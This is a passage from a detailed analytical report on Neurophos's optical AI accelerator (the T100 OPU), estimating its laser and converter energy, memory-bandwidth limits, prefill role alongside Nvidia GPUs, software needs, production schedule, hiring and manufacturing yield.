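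But the lasers have to produce much more light than the detectors receive. Engineers measure optical loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the light, and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. With a loss of 20 dB, 48 watts of laser light must enter the system for each array. If the lasers turn 10 percent of their electricity into light, they draw 480 watts.

Neurophos has not published its optical loss or laser efficiency, so both numbers are assumptions. The next table varies the loss and the precision and keeps laser efficiency at 10 percent.

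| Levels resolved in each output | Light detected | Laser electricity, 10 dB loss | 20 dB loss | 30 dB loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (4 bits) | 0.002 W | 0.2 W | 2 W | 19 W |
| 64 (6 bits) | 0.03 W | 3 W | 30 W | 300 W |
| 256 (8 bits) | 0.48 W | 48 W | 480 W | 4,800 W |

These figures are for one array, so a 235-POPS chip needs twice as much power. Precision has the largest effect, since two extra bits multiply the power by 16. An extra 10 dB of loss multiplies it by 10, while doubling the laser efficiency to 20 percent only halves it. With 20 dB of loss, the lasers for two arrays would need 960 watts at eight bits, well over the chip's entire power rating, but a manageable 60 watts at six bits.

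These figures all assume the lenient noise standard. The stricter one needs 12 times as much light, which would raise those 60 watts to about 720.

A loss of 20 dB is easy to reach. The light must enter the photonics chip, pass through a modulator, leave the chip, reflect off the metasurface, return and enter a detector. Losing half the light at each of these six stages leaves one sixty-fourth, a loss of 18 dB. Neurophos' *Staff Optical Design Engineer*, a job advertisement posted after the Series A, confirms that the OPU still has a free-space optical path. In July 2026 Neurophos also advertised for a photonics engineer to maintain an "end-to-end system link budget", a tally of the light gained and lost between laser and detector. That link budget would resolve much of the uncertainty in the table.

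In 2023, Bowen and colleagues called the optical contribution to energy use "negligible", estimating it at about 0.01 picojoules per value. They used the same number of photons but assumed that the optics and detectors were 80 percent efficient, a loss of about 1 dB, and did not include the electricity that lasers waste as heat. With 20 dB of loss and a 10 percent efficient laser, the estimate rises to 8.4 picojoules, more than the total of 5.9 picojoules available.

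Neurophos's advertisement for a laser director specifies wavelengths from 1,260 to 1,360 nanometers. Photons in that range carry about 18 percent more energy than at 1,550 nanometers, so using them would raise every power in the table by roughly that much. The advertisement gives more than 300 milliwatts, delivered through an optical fiber, as an example of the output the company wants from a laser. A single 300-milliwatt laser feeding one array with 20 dB of loss would supply about 345 photons per output, enough for 19 levels. With 10 dB of loss, it would supply ten times as many, enough for 59 levels.

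More lasers would help, but the eight-bit case with 20 dB of loss would need about 190 per array at the advertised wavelengths. The advertisement also covers injection locking, which uses light from one laser to keep another in step. This would let several lasers work together in a design that adds light waves as signed values.

Semiconductor optical amplifiers, which both advertisements mention, can also add light. They strengthen a beam as it passes through a chip, but they draw electricity and add noise. An amplifier just before a detector can't restore detail that the signal has already lost to shot noise. An amplifier works best early in the path, before most of the losses, where it affects the power budget much as a stronger laser would.

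A larger array may not reduce the laser energy per MAC, either. The largest possible sum grows in proportion to *N*, but positive and negative products mostly cancel, so a typical sum grows only as √*N*. Keeping the shot noise constant relative to a typical sum requires the number of photons per output at full brightness to grow in proportion to *N*. Because each output adds *N* products, the light per MAC stays constant. Bowen's claim in the press release on Silicon Catalyst's site that efficiency and speed both "improve as we scale up" therefore holds for the converters, but only until the lasers dominate energy use.

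### A low and a high estimate

The next table combines these figures for one pair of conversions. The low estimate uses Bowen and colleagues' component values with their improved modulator. The high estimate uses their current modulator, the DAC they cite, scaled to 8 bits, and the upper figure for the IBM ADC. The laser rows assume 6 bits with 10 dB of loss and 8 bits with 20 dB, both at 1,550 nanometers and 10 percent efficiency.

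| Part | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | 0.01 pJ | 1.1 pJ |
| Modulator | 0.5 pJ | 7 pJ |
| ADC | 0.25 pJ | 3.3 pJ |
| Laser | 0.05 pJ | 8.4 pJ |
| Total | 0.8 pJ | 19.8 pJ |
| Power at 235 POPS | about 90 W | about 2,300 W |

The 675-watt target lies well inside this range, so it doesn't break any physical limit. But the low estimate is unrealistic at 56 GHz. Replacing only its ADC with the IBM design raises the total to 2.6 to 3.9 picojoules, and using 1.1 picojoules for the DAC raises it further, to 3.6 to 5.0. The target would then leave 0.9 to 2.3 picojoules for the amplifiers, on-chip memory and control circuits. To meet it, Neurophos probably needs an efficient modulator, modest precision and no second reading for signs.

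If it does, the chip will use 5.7 femtojoules per MAC, about a quarter of the 25 that Bernstein gives for an eight-bit digital multiplication. Its lead over Nvidia's B200 would be larger, at 39-fold, because a B200 at its rated speed and power uses about 220 femtojoules per four-bit MAC. Most of that energy must go into moving data, control and other overheads, so the OPU can achieve such a lead only if it avoids most of those overheads as well. Holding weights in place is one way to do that. Bernstein estimates that a near-term, optimized version of a similar optical system would use one to two orders of magnitude less energy than a leading digital array. Neurophos's target falls within that range, though Bernstein's figure is also a calculation.

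### The server and the cooling system

A chip's power rating also leaves out other equipment that a data center has to run. In the eight-OPU server that xpu.pub describes, the chips leave 4.6 kilowatts for the host processor, networking, power conversion and fans or pumps. The lasers may also draw on that 4.6 kilowatts, since light that arrives through a fiber can come from a separate module whose power isn't counted in the chip's 675 watts.

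That rating might also exclude the stacked memory. If moving each bit takes 4 picojoules, an assumed but fairly typical figure, 20 terabytes per second of memory traffic would draw 640 watts per T100. That could explain why the T100's quoted power goes up to two kilowatts.

Dividing the server's 10 kilowatts across all the conversions needed for 2,000 POPS gives about 10.2 picojoules per pair of conversions. That is a larger energy budget than the chip's 5.9 picojoules, but the buyer pays for all the electricity the server uses, however Neurophos allocates it within the server.

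Cooling and power distribution in the building use additional electricity. If they add 10 percent, the server needs 11 kilowatts from the grid, and if they add 50 percent, it needs 15. GPU servers have the same overhead, so it lowers the efficiency of both systems without changing the ratio between them, unless the OPU needs unusual cooling. It might, because semiconductor lasers become less efficient as they warm up, and a laser that is 10 percent efficient turns 90 percent of its electricity into heat inside the device. Cooling it with colder water or a thermoelectric cooler would use more electricity.

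## Keeping the chip supplied with data

An OPU wastes electricity whenever its optical core lacks weights or inputs to multiply. A weight tile holds about half a megabyte, but a language model with 70 billion four-bit weights takes up 35 gigabytes, so the chip has to change tiles constantly. It can come close to its rated speed only if many input vectors pass through each tile before the chip replaces that tile.

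### Prefill, decode and weight reuse

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the prefill phase, a model can process all the prompt's tokens together at each layer. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Each token supplies one input vector to every weight matrix, so an 8,192-token prompt sends 8,192 vectors through each tile during prefill. During decode, each conversation supplies only one vector at a time, so servers process many conversations together as a batch. A batch of 256 conversations sends 256 vectors through each tile.

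The weights come from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Peddie gives the T100 768 gigabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 20 terabytes per second. A four-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip can read 40 trillion weights per second. At 470 POPS it performs 235 × 10^15 MACs per second, and each MAC uses one weight for one token:

tokens per weight = (235 × 10^15) / (40 × 10^12) = 5,875

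The T100 has to use each weight it reads from HBM for about 5,900 tokens, or its optical core sits idle waiting for memory. A prefill of 8,192 tokens is enough to keep the core busy, but a decode batch of 256 can use only 256/5,875 of the peak speed, or about 4 percent, which is 20 POPS. More memory capacity wouldn't change this, because bandwidth sets the limit and the 768 gigabytes can already hold about 1.5 trillion four-bit weights.

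Nvidia's Rubin GPU has nearly the same bandwidth, at 20.5 terabytes per second, according to Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, an analysis of Nvidia's prefill chip, the Rubin CPX. The CPX pairs a lot of arithmetic with cheap, slow memory. The T100 leans even further toward arithmetic:

| Chip | Four-bit peak | Memory bandwidth | Tokens per weight to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|
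| Rubin GPU | 35 POPS | 20.5 TB/s | about 430 |
| Rubin CPX, 2025 design | up to 30 POPS | 2 TB/s | up to 3,750 |
| T100 | 470 POPS | 20 TB/s | about 5,900 |

When decoding with a batch of 256, a Rubin GPU could reach about 21 POPS. The T100 would lose its 13-fold speed advantage, because memory would limit the speed of both chips.

These figures are for models that use all their weights for every token. Many recent large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, chooses eight of 384 experts for each token in a layer. If the tokens spread evenly, each expert gets only 171 tokens from an 8,192-token prompt, and the T100 would run those layers at about 3 percent of its peak. A server would need to process about 35 such prompts together to keep the core busy. A large service probably has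 enough traffic to do that, but a small one might not.

### Changing the weights

After the weights arrive from HBM, the metasurface has to switch to them, which takes about a microsecond in Bowen's 2024 design, according to Yole Group. At 56 GHz, 56,000 vectors could pass through the array in that time. An 8,192-token prompt passes through in 146 nanoseconds, so if the array then stopped for a microsecond to change its weights, it would be computing only 13 percent of the time.

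Digital chips commonly address this by keeping a second set of weights. Each element of the array could have two small memory cells. While one cell controlled the light, the chip would fill the other, and the element would then switch to it. Loading would add no delay as long as the computation took at least as long as the loading. The table assumes loading takes one microsecond.

| Vectors per tile | Time to compute | Share of time computing, one set of weights | Share of time computing, second set loading in the background |
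|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4.6 ns | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 8,192 | 146 ns | 13% | 15% |
| 56,000 | 1,000 ns | 50% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 3,571 ns | 78% | 100% |

The second set at most doubles the speed, which happens when loading and computing take equally long. It barely helps with an 8,192-token prompt. The chip would need about eight sets, one in use and seven loading, to compute continuously.

Extra memory cells also help only with the electrical part of the delay. If the microsecond is the time an element takes to respond to a new voltage, the chip needs spare optical arrays, which take up more area and require more complicated optics. Bowen's figure could describe either kind of delay.

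The T100 has probably become faster at switching tiles since 2024. Its 470 POPS is equivalent to four arrays at 56 GHz. If each array took a new tile every microsecond, as in 2024, the four would need only about 2 terabytes per second from HBM. The T100 has 20 terabytes per second, and Neurophos would have little reason to pay for that much bandwidth if switching were still so slow, though some of it could serve other data. To use all of it for weights, each array would need a new tile every 105 nanoseconds, about ten times as fast as in 2024. If the T100 instead sends four vectors at once through a single array, that array would have to switch about 40 times as fast as in 2024. Neurophos does not appear to have published a switching time for the T100, and prefill performance depends on it as much as on the 56 GHz clock.

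### Traffic inside the chip

The input vectors need even more bandwidth than the weights. Each vector has 1,024 four-bit values, or 512 bytes:

512 bytes × 56 billion vectors per second = 28.7 terabytes per second

One array alone needs more than the T100's entire HBM bandwidth, and the equivalent of four arrays needs 115 terabytes per second. The inputs therefore have to come from on-chip SRAM, which can supply the same vector to several tiles after a single read from HBM.

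The outputs add more data traffic because each final output for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is the sum of results from four tiles, and the chip has to keep running totals between tiles. At 16 bits per total, it writes 115 terabytes per second for each array and reads the same amount back. Including the inputs, the traffic is about 258 terabytes per second.

This traffic uses energy too. For every four-bit input value, the chip also moves 32 bits of running totals, for a total of 36 bits. At an assumed 0.1 picojoules per bit, that takes 3.6 picojoules, about 60% of the 5.9 picojoules that the 675-watt target allows for each pair of conversions. Designers can reduce the traffic, for example by adding the results from neighboring arrays before storing them or by keeping the totals at lower precision.

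SRAM and digital logic also run far more slowly than 56 GHz. At a clock speed of 1 GHz, they have to supply 56 vectors per cycle, which fast circuits at the edge of the core send out one after another. The core outputs 57,344 results per cycle. Vector units, which apply the same simple operation to many numbers at once, have to rescale these results and add them up.

Nvidia's coming Rubin HPC chip has more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the basic arithmetic units of a GPU, which Nvidia calls a record, according to ServerNews' Russian report *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026). At an assumed 2 GHz, those cores could perform fewer than two operations on each result from one Neurophos array. The T100's vector units can be much simpler than CUDA cores, but the chip needs a very large number of them.

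TechSpot reports that Neurophos's engineers call this supporting logic "the boondoggle". Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors* lists the need for massive amounts of vector units and SRAM among the company's unsolved problems. Much of the T100's design effort, and probably most of its silicon area, will have to go into ordinary electronics.

### The work that light does not do

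Some steps in a language model, including normalization and softmax, are not matrix multiplications, so the digital electronics have to do them. Normalization rescales each vector to keep its values at a standard size. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. For scores of 2 and 1, it calculates *e*² = 7.39 and *e*¹ = 2.72, then divides each by their sum to get 0.73 and 0.27.

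Attention is harder to classify. For each token, a model computes three vectors called the query, key and value. It multiplies each token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives a score for each pair. Softmax converts the scores to fractions, which the model uses to take a weighted average of the values. The multiplications by keys and values are matrix products, but the model computes both matrices from the prompt, so the chip cannot reuse them across different users' prompts as it does the model's weights.

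Attention products make up a larger share of all MACs as the prompt gets longer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they account for about 13 percent in a prefill of 8,192 tokens and about 71 percent at 131,072 tokens, the model's maximum prompt length. Operators most need faster prefill for long prompts.

The optical core could do these products if the chip loaded the keys and values in place of weights. But attention works in separate "heads", and each head's queries and keys in this model are only 128 numbers long, so comparing them would use an eighth of the array's 1,024-element width. The chip would also have to set the metasurface to newly computed numbers for every prompt and layer, so slow switching would hurt here too. Four-bit attention could also reduce accuracy. Nvidia kept the attention layers of one model at 16 bits in its four-bit tests.

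Doing attention in the electronics instead would be too slow at the 1.6 petaFLOPS in FP16 that xpu.pub lists for the eight-OPU server. For an 8,192-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, the optics would finish the weight multiplications in 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed, but the attention products would take 11 milliseconds in FP16. An Nvidia DGX B200, with 72 petaFLOPS in FP4 and 18 in FP16, would finish both in about 2.6 milliseconds. The Neurophos server would therefore take about four times as long as the DGX B200, which it is supposed to outperform by a factor of 28. Unless the FP16 figure is wrong, Neurophos must plan to run attention optically or in faster, lower-precision electronics.

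Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes this kind of limit. If a fraction *p* of a job's original running time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a GPU spends 100 milliseconds on a prompt, 90 of them on multiplications that an OPU does 40 times faster, the OPU cuts those 90 milliseconds to 2.25. The other 10 remain, so the whole job takes 12.25 milliseconds and runs only about 8 times faster.

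| Share of the original time that light speeds up 40 times | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0× |
| 90% | 8.2× |
| 95% | 13.6× |
| 99% | 28.8× |

Even an infinitely fast optical core would give only a tenfold speedup in the 90 percent case. If the electronics process one part of the prompt while the optical core processes another, the total falls from 12.25 milliseconds to 10. Neurophos can go below 10 milliseconds only by making the electronics faster as well. The same formula applies to energy, with shares of the original energy in place of shares of the time.

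### What "drop-in replacement" could mean

In *Neurophos: Interview with CEO Patrick Bowen*, an article for Jon Peddie Research, Harold reports Bowen's claim that the technology should act like a drop-in GPU replacement, with much higher performance per watt, "especially for prefill workloads". TechSpot reports that the company expects early customers to use the T100 for prefill, and that Bowen envisions linking a rack of 256 T100s to something like Nvidia's NVL576, a planned system of GPUs. The T100s would process the prompts, and the GPUs would generate the answers.

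So the T100 would replace some of a data center's GPUs and depend on the others. This plan is sensible because the T100 could use so little of its speed in decode. Some operators already run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, which is called disaggregated serving, and OPUs could in principle replace the prefill group. But a customer who runs both phases on one GPU server could not swap it for an OPU server and expect anything close to a 28-fold gain.

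It also limits how much a data center could save. *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, a Chinese news report (Li, 2026), cites Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who tracks electronics supply chains, as saying that processing inputs makes up more than half of the inference workload. If the share were half, and OPUs did that half 40 times faster, the whole workload would run just under twice as fast, by Amdahl's law. If the share were three-quarters, it would run 3.7 times as fast. Either speedup would be worth a lot to a company that spends billions on GPUs, but both are far below the hundredfold improvement in the funding announcement.

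The two racks also need a fast connection. Prefill produces a key and a value for every token in every layer, and the GPUs need all of these, known as the KV cache, to write the answer. For an 8,192-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes up 537 megabytes at one byte per number. At its full rated speed, a T100 would process that prompt in 0.28 milliseconds, so it would have to send 1.9 terabytes per second. An 800-gigabit Ethernet port carries 0.1 terabytes per second, so each chip would need 19 ports. Larger models do more arithmetic for each byte of cache, so with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, each chip would send about 0.5 terabytes per second and need five ports. A real T100 would run below its peak speed and send less, but the rack would need connections for 256 of them.

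A very fast chip could reduce the traffic between chips. Madhavan (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*, a talk from the optical-interconnect company Lightmatter, points out that prefill computation forces operators to split a model across chips even before memory runs out. The chips then have to exchange data to combine their partial results. If one T100 did the work of 13 Rubin GPUs, operators would need to split models across fewer chips. But Neurophos has not described how its chips will work together, according to xpu.pub.

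The proposed partner system, Nvidia's NVL576, may not be ready either. In July 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* described the system as eight racks joined by optical links, and said it would probably be late or ship only in small numbers. Bowen seems to have had a single rack in mind. Since the plan calls only for "something like" the NVL576, another group of GPUs would presumably work, but Neurophos would have to design the connection for whatever Nvidia sells.

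### The software

Developers who use Nvidia GPUs usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and Nvidia's libraries run it on the chip. To run the same models unchanged, the OPU needs a compiler that handles both the optics and the surrounding electronics.

One of the compiler's tasks is to choose the order of the work. To multiply 8,192 tokens by a large matrix, it could send every token through one tile before moving to the next. The chip would load each tile only once, but it would need about 17 megabytes of SRAM for that tile's running totals, at 16 bits each. With groups of 1,024 tokens, the totals take up only about 2 megabytes, but the chip has to load every tile eight times. The best choice depends on the switching time, the amount of SRAM and the length of the prompt.

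The compiler also has to divide the attention work between light and electronics, and choose scaling factors that keep the sums within the ADCs' range. Each chip needs its own calibration data, because no two metasurfaces will have exactly the same errors. Separate serving software has to assign prompts to OPUs, combine enough of them to keep the tiles busy, and send each KV cache to the right GPU in a format it can read.

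Nvidia already has much of this for its own chips. When it announced the Rubin CPX in September 2025, it said its complete AI software stack, including its Dynamo platform for scaling inference, would support the chip. Neurophos would have to make OPUs work with Dynamo or a similar system, or write its own.

There is little public evidence of progress on the software Neurophos promised with the funding round. The company does not appear to have released a compiler, programming guide or simulator that outside developers can use, and it has not published a demonstration of a complete language model running on an OPU. For now, "drop-in" describes what Neurophos intends to build. Early access would help because outside developers tend to find the operations that a compiler can't handle.

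### Nvidia's prefill chip

Nvidia's own separate prefill hardware has had a confusing history. According to *Rubin CPX*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, the original Rubin CPX was to have 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, which is cheaper than HBM, because computing speed limits prefill more than memory bandwidth does. Nvidia planned to release it at the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues called it a "game changer" for inference and argued that disaggregated serving needed specialized hardware for each phase to reach its full potential.

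By March 2026, the Rubin CPX was missing from Nvidia's roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was absent from the keynote at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. The slides instead featured the Groq 3 LPU, a processor based on technology from Groq, another AI chipmaker. ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia's representatives, when asked about the CPX, said the company was focusing on using LPUs to speed up decode, though it had never officially cancelled the CPX. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* described the chip as delayed, possibly until the Feynman generation of GPUs in 2028.

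Around the start of September, Kuo said that Nvidia had restarted the project with a different design. According to Li, the new CPX would have 168 gigabytes of HBM4 and nearly the computing speed of a standard Rubin GPU, and production would begin in the first quarter of 2027. Customers could buy 64 to 256 of the chips in separate racks, and Nvidia would recommend one CPX for every Rubin GPU. The CPX would build the KV cache and send it to the GPU over Ethernet. Bowen proposes a very similar arrangement for the T100.

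Then in November, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, reported that Nvidia had confirmed the CPX's cancellation. ServerNews, covering the same announcement that day, mentioned only that Nvidia had changed its plans for the chip. HardverFokusz.hu is a small site, so its report isn't conclusive. But the report is more recent than Kuo's and cites Nvidia, so the CPX has probably been dropped again.

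Nvidia did go ahead with specialized hardware for decode, announcing in August 2026 that the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of LPUs, was in full production alongside its Vera Rubin systems. In Nvidia's current range, ordinary GPUs handle prefill. Neurophos may therefore face less direct competition for a prefill chip, but Nvidia, which knows its customers' workloads far better than Neurophos does, has apparently given such chips a lower priority.

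## From test chip to production in 2028

Neurophos hopes to build its first complete systems by early 2028 and increase production later that year, SiliconANGLE reported in January. So far, public evidence of working hardware covers only individual modulators and one array of unstated size.

### The stages from modulator to product

A new chip of this kind has to pass through roughly seven stages, though a company can work on several at once. For each stage, the table lists the evidence that would show that the stage is complete and what Neurophos had made public by early December 2026.

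| Stage | Evidence of completion | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Single modulator | Measured contrast, optical loss, switching time and drift | Neurophos reported making and characterizing modulators by August 2025, without figures |
| Small array | Correct products from many elements at once, with error rates | Deep Tech Week mentions a "compute demonstration with a metasurface array" but not its size |
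| Full array | About a million working elements at the full vector rate | No published measurements |
| Integrated package | Speed, accuracy and power with lasers, converters and memory included | No published measurements |
| Running a model | Test scores and tokens per second, next to a GPU's | No published demonstration |
| Customer evaluation | Results or an order from a named customer | Planned for 2026, with a pilot in 2027 |
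| Volume production | Yield, reliability results and shipments | Planned for 2028 |

The full array could fail even if a small one works. A 1,024-by-1,024 array divides its light among 256 times as many elements as a 64-by-64 array, and each of its detectors has to add up 16 times as many products. A full array running at full speed would therefore be the most informative result Neurophos could publish next.

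Harold, who interviewed Bowen in 2026, writes that the company has "demonstrated key optical tensor-core silicon". A tensor core is a circuit for matrix multiplication, and the phrase could mean anything from a few test elements to most of the optical core.

SiliconANGLE's report of prototypes with this hundredfold performance is almost certainly wrong. According to Flaherty's *Neurophos to test out optical AI chip in Norway*, Neurophos had "fabricated, demonstrated, and characterized" its modulators, but the claim that an OPU could match 100 GPUs on 1 percent of the energy rested on "end-to-end simulation results". *Terakraft and Neurophos Partner on AI Computing* (2025), a trade notice about the same project, attributes that performance to "future" OPUs. For SiliconANGLE to be right, Neurophos would have had to build and measure a complete chip in the following five months, but TechSpot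 reported in early 2026 that even the proof-of-concept chip was unfinished.

### Which dates have moved

Bowen told EE Times in 2024 that Neurophos planned to have test chips by summer. The company doesn't appear to have announced when they arrived. They may have come on time, since Neurophos had working modulators by August 2025 at the latest, but the chip meant to test the claimed power and compute density came later.

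In December 2023, Bowen told GeekWire, "We're hoping to hit market by 2027." The target is now 2028, a delay of a few months to a little over a year, depending on whether he meant the end or the beginning of 2027. That is a modest delay for a new kind of chip. Limited funding may be part of the reason, because the $7.2 million seed round had to last 25 months.

| Milestone | Announced | Target | Position in December 2026 |
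|---|---|---|---|
| Test chips | 2024 | Summer 2024 | Arrival date not public |
| Market entry | December 2023 | 2027 | Now 2028 |
| Terakraft pilot | August 2025 | 2027 | No announced change |
| Hardware for customers to evaluate | January 2026 | 2026 | No announced delivery |
| Volume production | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 or later that year | No announced change |
| Small production facility in Austin | September 2026 | Late 2026 | No announced opening |

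The next milestone Neurophos has promised is evaluation hardware. The funding announcement on Silicon Catalyst's site lists "early-access developer hardware" among the uses of the money, and *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* says potential customers would be able to evaluate it during 2026. daily.dev's summary of the IEEE Spectrum article goes further, describing hyperscalers as evaluating proof-of-concept chips this year.

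Neurophos may have delivered this hardware privately, since large customers often require secrecy. But its September announcement mentions no delivery, and neither does the description of Bowen's November podcast interview, Following the Photons' *Expert Insights*. Customers would also learn much less from a proof-of-concept chip than from a developer system with software, and delivering the chip alone would fulfill the January promise only on the loosest reading.

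The schedule for 2028 looks tight. If making and packaging the final chips takes six months and testing them in complete servers takes another six, Neurophos would have to send its final design to the factory around the start of 2027 to have systems ready in early 2028. Correcting a serious fault in the chips might add nine months, which would use up the rest of 2028. These durations are assumptions, but they are fairly typical of large chips, and most complex designs need at least one correction.

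Even if Neurophos keeps to its schedule, it expects to ship thousands of chips at first, not tens of thousands, according to TechSpot. Five thousand T100s would fill about 20 of the 256-chip racks that Bowen envisions. Q.ANT, a competing maker of photonic processors, has scheduled commercial systems for earlier, in the second half of 2027, according to *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026).

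### The pilot in Norway

Neurophos and Terakraft announced their agreement on 22 August 2025. They plan to install OPUs alongside GPUs in one of Terakraft's data centers in 2027, under what they call a commercial early access program. Terakraft's chairman, Giorgio Sbriglia, told Flaherty that the chips would serve "select enterprise clients". Neither Flaherty nor the trade notice gives the number of chips or mentions a purchase.

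The site runs on hydropower and uses lake water for cooling. Its power usage effectiveness is below 1.1, meaning that cooling and other overheads add less than 10 percent to the electricity its computers use. That would keep the pilot's electricity bill low without affecting a comparison between the OPUs and the GPUs.

If the first complete systems arrive only in 2028, a pilot in 2027 has to use earlier hardware. It could still be the first good test of the company's claims outside its own laboratory. The most useful pilot would run the same language model twice, once on GPUs alone and once with OPUs handling prefill, and compare accuracy, speed and electricity use, measured at the rack's power inlet. A pilot that ran only a few selected matrix multiplications would leave most questions about memory, attention and software unanswered.

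### Hiring since the funding round

Much of what Neurophos has announced since January concerns staffing. In April, Neurophos (2026) reported that its headcount had nearly tripled since the Series A and that it expected to double again by the end of the year. On 10 September, the company said it had grown fourfold that year and was on track to grow "another 2x by year-end". Hiring therefore slowed over the summer, and the company would have to hire much faster in the last months of the year to reach that target.

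The September announcement also named Nathan Kundtz, who sat on Neurophos's board in 2023, as chief technology officer. Kundtz founded Kymeta, which makes satellite antennas from metamaterials, and took it from early concept to commercial deployment. That experience is relevant, although Kymeta's antennas work with radio waves, whose much longer wavelengths allow far larger structures.

Kundtz is at least the third person to hold the post in under three years, after Tom Driscoll and Hod Finkelstein, who still held it in January. The September announcement does not mention Finkelstein or explain the change. The change could reflect a disagreement about the design or a shift from research toward manufacturing, but there isn't enough public information to tell.

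Nigel Toon, who co-founded the British AI chip company Graphcore and led it until SoftBank bought it in 2024, joined the board. Doug Wightman, a co-founder of the AI chip company Groq, had become an adviser in April.

Several other appointments suggest that Neurophos is preparing for production. Suohai Mei, its head of product engineering, came from Nvidia, where Mei ran engineering for optics packaged next to chips. Tsachy Holovinger, who runs quality and reliability, spent more than a decade on similar work for Intel's Xeon processors.

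Job advertisements give a rougher picture of how much work remained. Neurophos' *VP of Product Engineering* (2026), posted two weeks before the funding announcement, sought someone to build the product engineering organization "from the ground up". In April, Neurophos' *Principal Calibration Engineer* (2026) used the same phrase about the calibration architecture, the overall plan for measuring and correcting each chip's errors.

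In July, Neurophos's job advertisement *VP of Systems* (2026) sought someone to lead the development of the company's servers and racks, including their circuit boards, power supply and first start-up. The successful candidate would also approve the design at three standard checkpoints (engineering, design and production validation). Yet xpu.pub had reported in February that Neurophos was already pre-selling a T100 server. The server design was probably unfinished when pre-sales began, although companies sometimes advertise for people to take over work that is well advanced.

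Neurophos also plans to open what it calls a low-rate initial production facility in Austin by the end of 2026. A facility like this builds early units in small numbers so the company can check whether it can make them consistently. Outside foundries will make the chips, so the Austin facility will presumably handle assembly, optical alignment and testing. It may also supply the units for the Norwegian pilot.

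### Keeping the optics aligned

Small movements inside the package rarely matter in an ordinary chip, but they do in an OPU. Both need accurate electrical connections, but an OPU also has to keep its light on the right elements of the metasurface. Each element is about 5 micrometers wide, so if the light shifted by that much, the chip would multiply each input by the weight meant for its neighbor.

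Heat alone could cause such a shift. A 20-millimeter support that warms by 30 degrees Celsius lengthens by about 14 micrometers if it is made of aluminum, 5 if titanium, and 0.7 if Invar, an iron-nickel alloy that expands very little. Neurophos' *Principal Optomechanical Design Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from May, names both titanium and Invar as materials for the work. Tilting a mirror 10 millimeters from the array by only 0.0014 degrees would also move the light by half a micrometer, a tenth of an element.

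Assemblers of optical equipment commonly use active alignment, in which a machine switches on the device, moves a part until the signal is strongest, then fixes the part in place. Neurophos plans to use this method at its own site and its assembly partners' sites. The method is slow, but the first production run is small. At an assumed 30 minutes per unit, one machine running around the clock could align 5,000 units in about 104 days.

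The alignment must then survive shipping and years of use. The engineer sought in the May advertisement would be responsible for testing assemblies against vibration, shock, repeated heating and cooling, and long-term movement. These tests take time, and a late failure could force a mechanical redesign even if every chip works.

### Making a million elements that work

Yield is the share of manufactured parts that are good enough to sell. If one element in a million fails, an array of 1,024 by 1,024 has a 35 percent chance of being perfect. If one in 100,000 fails, almost no arrays are perfect.

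The array can tolerate a few failed elements. With random four-bit weights and inputs, an element stuck at zero changes its row's output by about 3 percent of a typical value, or roughly one level of the eight-bit ADC in the earlier example. Designers can also add spare columns and route inputs around bad columns. A failed detector or input modulator does more damage because it affects a whole row or column of 1,024 elements.

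Small variations between working elements could be harder to handle than failed elements. A resonator's natural frequency depends partly on its dimensions. If the frequency varies in proportion to size, a 2-nanometer error in a 200-nanometer resonator shifts it by 1 percent. At the illustrative *Q* of 100, that shift equals the full width of the band to which the resonator responds, and is ten times the roughly 0.1 percent shift an electrical signal might provide. Changing the laser's wavelength could correct an error shared by the whole array, but not differences between elements.

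In July, Neurophos was still hiring people to measure such differences. Its *Optical Test Engineer* (2026) describes a job testing metasurfaces on whole wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make many chips) and as individual chips. The tests cover reflectance, resonance, contrast and response time, and the company will use the results to assess yield. Standard chip testers mostly touch metal contacts with fine needles, but these tests also need lasers, microscopes and infrared cameras.

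Calibrating a finished array should be quicker. It has 1,024 detectors, so the chip could light one column at a time and measure one element in every row at once. Testing all 16 settings would take 16,384 steps, or about 16 milliseconds if each step took a microsecond. Accounting for interactions between neighboring elements would take more measurements. The advertised calibration work runs from the first tests on the wafer to setup at the customer's site, so Neurophos evidently does not expect one factory calibration to be enough.

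The ordinary electronics also have yield problems. If there were 0.1 random defects per square centimeter, about 98 percent of 25-square-millimeter optical cores would have no defects, compared with 45 percent of 800-square-millimeter digital chips. GPU makers work around defects by disabling faulty blocks, and Neurophos could do the same with its memory and vector units.

### Joining the parts

An OPU combines parts from several kinds of factory. Besides the three chips in Bowen's 2024 design, it needs lasers and memory. Laser makers usually use compounds such as indium phosphide because silicon emits light very poorly. The memory comes from another supplier.

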